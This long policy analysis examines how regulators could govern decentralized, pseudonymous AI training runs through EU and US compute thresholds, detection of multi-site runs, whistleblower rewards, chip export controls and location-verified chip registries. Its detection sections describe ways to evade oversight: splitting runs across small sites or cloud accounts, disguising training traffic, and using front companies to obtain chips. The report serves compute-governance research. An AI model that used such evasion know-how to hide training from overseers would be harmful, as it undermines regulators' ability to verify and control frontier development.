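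Covenant-72B's permissive license probably qualifies. The network paid contributors in tokens for training the model, but people who download it pay nothing. The remaining requirements are the copyright policy and the data summary, which Covenant AI could produce without much trouble. If it produced neither, a regulator would have a fairly minor violation to pursue.

### People who modify a published model

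Most pseudonymous developers fine-tune models that others have trained, and the EU's rules for providers rarely apply to them. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, that threshold is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on about 370 billion additional tokens. This would cost roughly $700,000 at the prices the original participants paid. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes about 1/3,700 of the threshold compute.

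Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's compute, the test becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times the compute used for all of Covenant-72B's training, and pseudonymous fine-tuners are unlikely to come close to it.

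The Commission chose this rule deliberately. Many European businesses adapt existing models, and a spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that a small modification shouldn't trigger the full set of obligations. Even those whose changes are large enough to trigger obligations usually have to document only those changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But if the model has systemic risk, they must meet every obligation for such models and notify the Commission.

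The rule makes sense for a business that adapts a chatbot to its own products. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters, since a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safety training. The company that published the original model remains that model's provider, but it has no control over what strangers do with their copies.

### Who counts as the provider or developer

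The AI Act defines a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Neither definition fits very well when many strangers develop a model together.

Covenant AI is by far the best candidate for the provider of Covenant-72B, since it coordinated the project and released the model under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it may sometimes be the consortium as a whole.

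The people who supplied chips are much weaker candidates for developer status, because they had no control over the model's design or release. California's definition also depends on the computing power that "the person has used". If 70 contributors split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP evenly, each would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁴, far below the state's threshold. Whoever initiated the run might still count as its developer, but only if a court attributed everyone else's compute to that person. The FRONTIER Act uses "entity" instead of "person", which may make its definition even harder to apply to a loose network.

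People who write training software have less to do with any particular model. Arthur Douillard and colleagues described the DiLoCo training method for anyone to use, but this does not make them providers of the models that other people train with it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could still cover such work because it would restrict research that undermines verification, and methods for training over slow connections are an obvious candidate.

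Token holders may have financed a training run or voted for it, but calling that developing a model would stretch the term. The Sanders–Casar bill could cover them more easily. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would forbid funding or possessing a banned system as well as developing or deploying one, and would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Buying a project's tokens might count as funding a banned system, and keeping a downloaded copy would count as possessing one.

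If there is no company, the most practical target is whoever published the weights, because publishing them puts the model on the market. When a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the host, as the provider. For CrowdGPT, the agency would have the name "Vxtzq" but no legal person to fine. It would have no case anyway, because a model this small would fall below every threshold in the table even if it were trained on a trillion tokens.

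The AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative inside it, who keeps the documentation and answers the regulator's questions. This gives regulators a way to reach a foreign company that wants European customers. However, the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from this requirement too, and a developer who is trying to stay hidden is unlikely to appoint anyone.

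### How compute thresholds lose their grip

Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, but the relation between the two keeps changing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set performance records. California's law would not class the models below 10²⁶ FLOP as frontier models, although Anthropic may still have duties because of other models it has trained.

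Kaplan attributes this efficiency to better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If this continues, a group could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models with a run the size of Covenant-72B after:

log 208 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.9 years

That assumes decentralized runs don't grow at all. If they also grew fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the combined rate would be fifteenfold a year and the wait would shrink to about two years. These figures are rough, because the threefold rate is a historical average and improvements that help large runs may help small ones less.

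Reinforcement learning further complicates the rules because it can make a model more capable after its initial training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. California's law accounts for this by counting compute from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward its threshold. But an agency that watched only for large initial runs would miss reinforcement learning, which is the kind of training that scattered machines handle best.

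A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with the power to do so. But the regulator would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If the limit started at 16 H100-equivalents and fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 0.6 of an H100 after three years and roughly one high-end gaming card after four. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research into better algorithms instead, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

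Fixed thresholds capture more and more of the models that large companies make. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. It also considers thresholds that move with the largest training run to date, which would capture a steadier number of models each year. An agency with a small staff might prefer a moving threshold, but such a threshold would leave out decentralized runs almost by definition, since they are so far behind the frontier.

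### Thresholds as a first filter, and the alternatives

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can calculate the compute before training begins, regulators can check it more cheaply than they can test capabilities, and a high threshold exempts nearly all small developers. Closer evaluation can then determine which of the remaining models need strict rules. The AI Act partly works this way, because a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

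This seems right for companies, which know their own figures and have reasons to report them honestly. It is much less convincing for pseudonymous and decentralized developers. A secretive group may not report anything, and the filter is designed to let small projects through.

Rules could depend directly on capability. Anthropic proposes combining measurements of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how large a part AI plays in building new systems. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories. A regulator wouldn't need such access to test an open-weights model because it could download a copy, but only once the model was available to everyone.

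Capability rules are also hard to write. The Sanders–Casar bill covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have some of the listed traits. On that reading, a pseudonymous developer who fine-tuned a strong enough open model could face prison, and so could the people who downloaded it.

Another option is to regulate by company size. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the state's lawmakers replaced a test based on compute spending with a $500 million revenue threshold. California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies above the same figure. Revenue is easy to check and remains a meaningful measure when algorithms improve. But a volunteer network may have no revenue, and Covenant AI presumably earns far less than $500 million.

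Finally, a state can regulate how people use a model instead of how developers make it. The AI Act has such rules for areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and laws against fraud or abusive imagery apply whatever the model's size. If a bank uses an anonymous group's model, regulators can still find the bank and revoke its license. This makes rules on use the easiest to apply to decentralized models, but they do little about anonymous users, and they come too late if the first serious misuse is a catastrophe.

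## Detecting a training run spread over many sites

Once an agency knows which rule applies, it has to find the computers. Anyone with satellite images can find the largest AI data centers. A run the size of Covenant-72B would be much harder to spot, even if all its chips were in one building. An agency could still have read about that run, because its organizers had to recruit strangers. If a group kept quiet, an agency would be most likely to detect it through its purchases and hiring.

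### Why large data centers are easy to find

Epoch AI keeps a public database of 96 AI data centers. In late November 2026, the centers' computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The site with the most computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and draws 946 megawatts.

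Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find such places. News reports and company announcements usually narrow the search to a city or county. The researchers then look at satellite images for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation, all together. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

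The cooling equipment also gives away a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

computing power draw = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They expect their estimates of how much power the computers draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Permits are also useful on their own, because diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit that lists how many there are and how much power they supply.

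Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is missing because the database concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, not because it is hidden. But Epoch also acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, that some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and that it often can't tell who is renting a site. A state could fill many of these gaps by demanding records from electricity companies, landlords and the firms that supply chips, generators and cooling equipment.

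### Which signs fade

Colossus 2 draws about 850 watts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the eight B200s of a typical Covenant-72B participant would draw about 15 kilowatts, and the 24 participants active on average would together draw about 370 kilowatts. That is less than half a percent of 100 megawatts, so satellites would have missed this run wherever its chips were.

Even a run that crosses California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can be fairly small. Over 100 days, it would take about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed and draw roughly 25 megawatts. An electricity company would certainly notice a single customer using that much power, but if the load were divided among hundreds of ordinary buildings, it would need no new substation or conspicuous cooling, and might need no permit.

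Dividing a run among cloud companies has a similar effect, because the developer looks like a modest customer to each one. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. They think investigators might detect it from how much data groups of machines exchange and which addresses they contact, but that this would be difficult unless the cloud companies share information.

Other signs of the training run remain, because somebody still has to buy or rent every chip, find space and electricity for it, and repair it when it fails. Spreading the hardware over many sites increases the number of these transactions and usually the number of people who handle them.

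### Public runs advertise themselves

The organizers of a permissionless run have to tell strangers that it exists, give them software, and persuade them that they will be credited for their work. Recruitment material generally describes the hardware a contributor needs, the size of the model and the amount of text it will train on. An agency can calculate the planned compute from the model size and the amount of text, so it may know before the run starts which thresholds the run will cross.

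The code repository shows how contributions travel between machines and therefore which outside services the run depends on, such as Covenant-72B's storage at Cloudflare. It also lists the accounts of the software's developers. The blockchain shows which keys earned rewards and when, and Lidin and colleagues used this record to count at least 70 identifiers. An agency could make the same count during a run to track participation. It could also use the live progress dashboards that several projects publish to estimate when a run will pass a threshold. Covenant-72B trained for about 80 days, long enough for a regulator watching for such runs to write to the company behind it.

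These records are less complete than they look. One person can hold several keys, and a key does not show where its holder's machines are. The blockchain records credits and payments, but the training happens on other machines, so an agency would mostly have to rely on the organizers' own figure for the number of tokens processed. Organizers who expected enforcement could instead recruit privately, but they would have fewer potential contributors, any of whom could inform on them.

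### How well the countermeasures might work

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers a well-funded developer trying to hide a multi-site run from authorities who are actively searching for it. The paper's simulation suggests that such a developer could exceed every compute threshold in current law using sites too small to require registration under the draft treaty, though costs would rise steeply with the size of the run. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

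This prediction goes far beyond what anyone has tried. The simulation's efficiency figures come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training at once. Rahman extrapolates by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula that converts compute into model quality is also uncertain at this scale, and the error could favor either side. The simulation is also generous to the developer, who never runs out of good training text and can take up to two years.

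The paper also rates six countermeasures by how well each would work if a government adopted it:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
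| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These are one researcher's judgments, and only those about bandwidth and memory draw on the simulation. The "high" rating for bandwidth caps is puzzling, because elsewhere Rahman calls them too easy to evade. Rahman seems to have assumed that a government could keep fast connections from everyone who might misuse them. It couldn't audit that many customers, so it would have to slow down whole neighborhoods.

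Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would close a gap in rules that define a large cluster only by its speed. By the simulation's estimate, a developer training in secret would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. The run would still be possible, but investigators would have more to find.

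These measures would have little existing regulation to build on. A US executive order required owners to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, but the order ended in January 2025. The EU and California regulate models above a compute threshold but don't require anyone to register hardware.

### Watching internet traffic

The machines in a training run have to exchange data, which can leave a recognizable pattern in internet traffic. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, repeatedly computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds. But internet companies can see only the volume, timing and destination of most traffic, because its content is encrypted. Rahman finds that a large run could need less capacity per site than an average American home connection offers, and that a careful developer could disguise the pattern without slowing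 the training. Rahman leaves open whether better detection methods exist, but expects the developer to have the advantage.

Even a very accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose it examined 100 million connections, caught all 500 sites of a secret run, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 100,500 connections, and only one in 200 would belong to the run. This would require the state to collect records of when millions of households are online and whom they contact. Rahman rates the burden on the public as only "medium", which seems too low for surveillance on this scale.

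Monitoring network traffic is easier to defend when it is limited to a site investigators already suspect. They can seek permission to record which addresses that site contacts, and may find other sites that way.

### Paying insiders to report

Training a large model normally takes many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centers. A secret run over many sites also needs staff to buy, install and repair the equipment. Rahman argues that the number of potential informants therefore grows with the number of sites.

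If each of n insiders has an independent chance p of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 18% with 20 insiders and 87% with 200. Real insiders are not independent, since a group can hire only loyal people and watch them closely. Many would also have nothing to report. An electrician who installs a few servers may not know what they are for. Baker and colleagues add that AI itself could shrink the workforce by taking over engineering tasks.

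A reward program is meant to raise p. Rahman's model is the program run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC then pays the informant 10% to 30% of the money it collects, using a fund financed by violators' penalties. It normally pays the full 30% when that is unlikely to exceed $5 million, unless the informant delayed reporting, joined in the wrongdoing or obstructed an internal investigation.

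Informants who took part in the misconduct can still receive a reward. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the informants had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. A reward program for AI violations would need the same flexibility, because the people working on a secret training run know the most about it.

The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, an average of about $1.25 million each. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the awards more than doubled the year after. Such a system also requires a lot of sorting. Of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 came from two people.

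Paying informants a share of the fine works badly when there is little to collect. In 2025, one informant qualified for an SEC award but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which would not exceed the SEC's minimum for an award, and a volunteer network may have no assets. A program aimed at small AI developers would probably have to offer informants fixed sums from public funds.

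Congress has considered a similar program for smuggled chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create it at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. Informants would get 10% to 30% of the fines collected, along with confidentiality and protection from retaliation, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes Senate* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The agency would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days.

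A House committee approved its version 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version in May without opposition. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the latest action as "held at the desk", meaning the House had received the Senate bill but not yet acted on it.

The act would cover illegal exports, so someone who reported a secret run on lawfully bought chips would receive no reward. Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training. Either program would be much less effective against a foreign government, which can threaten its own people and keep them away from American officials. That explains the "low" rating against states.

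### Following the money

American banks must report cash transactions above a certain amount, and customers who split a large sum into smaller payments to stay below it commit an offense called structuring. Financial investigators already catch them by linking accounts and adding up the payments.

An agency could treat chips in much the same way. It could search suppliers' sales records for buyers that share owners, addresses or bank accounts, then compare their combined purchases with their leases, electricity contracts and payrolls. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether a company's cash flows are consistent and whether its explanation makes sense. For instance, the agency would have reason to question a large AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

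The smuggling record suggests that private purchases of AI hardware worth millions or billions of dollars can be hard to detect, although Rahman expects them to be easy to detect in a market economy. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks that each handled deals worth more than $100 million despite export controls. Investigators or journalists eventually learned of these networks, but a training run may need only a few months, so it could finish before anyone discovered the purchase.

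The method is weakest against decentralized training. If contributors use machines they already own, the organizers make no large purchase. A Covenant-72B participant who rented hardware at $50 an hour spent about $36,000 a month, which is an ordinary bill for a small AI company.

### Inspections and layers of evidence

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice, up to 18 times a year, under a treaty that took effect in 2011. Those inspectors chose from lists of declared bases, but an agency looking for a secret training run must first work out which sites to visit.

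A successful visit to one site can reveal much about the rest of the run, since the machines may hold part of the model and the addresses of other machines, and the paperwork may show who paid. But a run can survive losing a few sites, and its organizers would have time to clear out the others. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites in one coordinated operation.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They judge the whole system by its weakest part, because a cheater will choose whatever kind of violation is hardest to detect.

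The hardest part of detecting secret runs is finding undeclared hardware. Sensors in registered data centers can't detect activity in unregistered buildings. The technical layers also need years of research, while states could set up the human layers fairly soon. The three human layers may be less independent than they look, because a small, loyal group defeats all of them at once.

Baker and colleagues designed the proposal to catch developers who use thousands of chips over several months, not every developer. Covenant-72B typically used fewer than 200 chips. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could still find a violation spread over thousands of consumer machines, because it would probably involve many accomplices.

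### False alarms and grounds for an inspection

Many lawful activities look like part of a training run. Cryptocurrency miners fill buildings with machines that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Film studios render images on racks of graphics cards, and university laboratories train models for ordinary research. Gamers own the same kind of cards that most machines in the Pluralis-8B run used.

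Investigators can easily rule out some of these. A cryptocurrency miner can show the coins it has produced, which anyone can quickly verify. Rendering farms mostly use a different kind of memory from AI data-center chips, so Rahman's memory limit would not affect them. It would not affect standard eight-chip servers either. Research is harder to rule out because it may use the same chips and software. Power measurements can sometimes distinguish training a model from running one, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to identify the kind of training.

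Finding AI training at a site would prove very little, since training is legal almost everywhere. The agency would have to show that the machines belonged to a larger run and that the run as a whole broke a rule. Rahman concedes that investigators may be unable to show this even after finding one of the sites.

Ambiguous signs therefore warrant graded responses. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then opening a focused investigation, and only later imposing closer monitoring, a temporary pause or partial penalties. High electricity use, encrypted traffic or an anonymous tip might justify asking for an explanation but shouldn't justify a search.

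Several independent pieces of evidence can together justify inspecting a site. Suppose one in a thousand buildings with unusual power use hides part of an illegal run. An insider's detailed report that is 50 times more likely for a building involved in the run than for one that isn't raises the probability to about 5%. Purchase records that independently match the report, and are ten times more likely for an involved building, raise it to about one in three. That seems enough to inspect a commercial server room whose owner has refused to explain what it does, provided a judge or another independent body agrees. The standard should be higher for a private home, and one gaming computer would contribute so little to a large run that searching for it would rarely be worthwhile.

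## Restricting access to chips and rented computing power

An agency may be able to keep the organizers of secret training runs from getting chips even if it can't find every run. This works best against the largest runs, which need hundreds of thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. It is much less effective against a run the size of Covenant-72B, which needs about one in every 100,000 of the world's AI chips.

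### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at 88%. This figure somewhat overstates Nvidia's position, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which are not graphics processors. Nvidia has no chip factories and relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

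TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it.

Sastry and colleagues gave the first full account of how governments could use this concentration. A government could learn who is building powerful models by tracking chips, steer chips toward uses it favors, and deny them to people who break its rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

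The United States makes few of these chips, but it claims authority over foreign-made ones that depend on American technology. This lets it forbid a Taiwanese factory to supply a Chinese buyer, provided the factory knows who the buyer is. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If this is true, the controls failed on a very large scale at the most important point in the supply chain.

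### How much leakage a threshold can tolerate

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose a developer uses 35% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then needs:

10²⁵ ÷ (0.35 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,300 chips

Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, so this is 0.02% of the stock. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The last column of the table treats each of those chips as one H100.

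| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of the 2025 stock | Runs that 450,000 chips could power at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ (EU's lower threshold) | 33 | 0.0002% | 14,000 |
| 4.8 × 10²³ (Covenant-72B) | 160 | 0.001% | 2,800 |
| 10²⁵ (EU's upper threshold) | 3,300 | 0.02% | 140 |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 33,000 | 0.2% | 14 |
| 10²⁷ | 330,000 | 2% | 1 |

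Small leaks of chips therefore defeat a ban with a low compute threshold but matter little if the threshold is high. If a state kept 99.9% of all chips in approved hands, the remaining 15,700 would be enough for almost five simultaneous runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only a twentieth of what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs. The developer would also have to bring the leaked chips under common control, which is much harder with the 330,000 chips needed for the larger run than with the 3,300 needed for the smaller one.

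The stock of chips has grown since Epoch AI's count. If its data-center database covers 46% of capacity and each H100-equivalent uses 850 watts, as at Colossus 2, the 15.1 gigawatts it lists imply about 39 million H100-equivalents by November 2026. The true number is probably lower, because many sites have older chips that use more power for the same work. The coverage figure is also uncertain, so a range of 25 to 40 million seems reasonable. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 0.01% of that stock, so the controls have to be even tighter to prevent one.

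### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes these controls the best available test of whether a state can keep chips from determined buyers. They do not test control over small AI developers, because the rules depend mainly on the buyer's country. A pseudonymous group in America or most of Europe can legally buy or rent the same chips.

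Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviewed, gives two reasons why smuggling chips is fairly easy. Manufacturers make the chips outside the United States, where American police have difficulty intervening. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so somebody can divert it at several points.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS, a Washington think tank, have used these cases to model the total, but they have to estimate how much smuggling has escaped notice:

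total smuggling = detected smuggling ÷ (1 − share that is hidden)

If half of the smuggling is hidden, the total is twice the detected amount, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times that amount. The same evidence can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of five, and the figure of 450,000 could be much too high or much too low.

US prosecutors have brought cases against some smugglers. In August 2025, US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California over the alleged smuggling of tens of millions of dollars' worth of graphics processors, according to GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025). Its reporters traveled around Asia and interviewed middlemen, users and independent repair shops, some of which salvage parts from broken processors. They found that people in China trade the restricted chips quite openly, since doing so breaks American law but not Chinese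 law. American prosecutors can mostly reach only people and companies outside China.

Nvidia's account of chip smuggling changed over the same period. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements.

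*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators asked in particular about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia system for detecting smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This matters for any scheme that relies on sellers to screen buyers, because Nvidia has far more money and staff for this than most resellers do and still can't say where all its chips went.

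Analysts disagree about whether the controls have worked. The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield considers them "mostly successful" at limiting the spread of the best chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a fast-growing grey market and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. The smuggling estimate, about 3% of the 2025 stock, is compatible with both views. Smuggling on that scale is a minor problem for a policy meant to keep a rival country behind, but it would mean complete failure for one meant to stop every run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

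### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country and use them over the internet. For years, Chinese companies could do this without breaking the main export rules, though the US government now disputes that some past arrangements were legal. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* introduced a license requirement. It applies when a seller knows that chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company.

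A data center that bought its chips for other customers also needs a license before it starts to serve a Chinese company on this scale. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19 to get one. The rule requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are largely exempt.

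Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing as a total processing performance of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In 100 days, that many chips could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times the amount used to train Covenant-72B. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take them more than 14 months.

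Data centers that work together as a single unit count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing its work among a provider's buildings. But even if the rule treated all of Covenant-72B's contributors as one data center, their chips would fall below the threshold. An average of 24 participants were active at a time, with the equivalent of about 430 H100s between them. The rule also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and a loose network of pseudonymous people may not have one.

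The same rule that extended the government's controls over rented chips also removed an export classification that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights in January 2025.

### Checking who rents

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and governments could ask cloud companies to do the same. A cloud company would establish each customer's identity, ultimate owner, key staff, and purpose for renting the chips. This is technically easy because the company already has billing records and knows how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how those chips are connected.

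The United States has tried to require identity checks on people who rent chips, but only for foreign customers. An October 2023 executive order directed American cloud companies to verify those customers' identities and report when the customers trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The November 2026 rule restores a narrower version. It requires chip exporters, chip factories and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, but it doesn't require identity checks for everyone who rents chips.

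Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed a version that focuses on large customers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without having to look at the customer's data or code. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours at 35% of peak speed, so a provider could set the first warning at a tenth of that, or 800,000 H100-hours. A typical fine-tuning job, which runs eight H100s for four hours, uses 32 H100-hours.

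Providers could also try to recognize training from how a customer's chips behave. Classifiers that use signs such as power consumption and memory traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. This result comes from customers who weren't trying to disguise their activity, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who are. The classifiers also become less accurate when a customer splits its training among several providers.

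Identity checks work well only if providers share what they learn. Otherwise, a customer refused by one provider can go to another, or to a country without the rule. A company that owns its chips avoids the checks. Checks on renters would therefore do most to stop small groups that need many chips for a short time and can't afford to buy them. Several of the more ambitious decentralized projects roughly fit this description.

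### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give every advanced chip a serial number and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Such a registry is practical because few factories can make these chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make reasonably modern ones. Customs records could help find chips that have left the legal supply chain, because unusual trade through a third country may indicate smuggling.

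A registry records where a chip should be, but inspectors or technology have to establish whether it is there. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares several ways of checking, including satellite positioning. Only physical inspections and a method based on signal delays met its standards for security and accuracy. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning signals often can't get through data center walls and that people can fake them.

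The delay method uses trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. If a landmark server there gets the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. Someone who interferes with the connection can slow the reply down but can't speed it up. A slow reply is only weak evidence of smuggling, because internet connections are often slow for innocent reasons.

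Some existing chips could support location verification. The H100 has a secure area that can prove the chip's identity to an outside computer, and Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions demonstrations of the delay method on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

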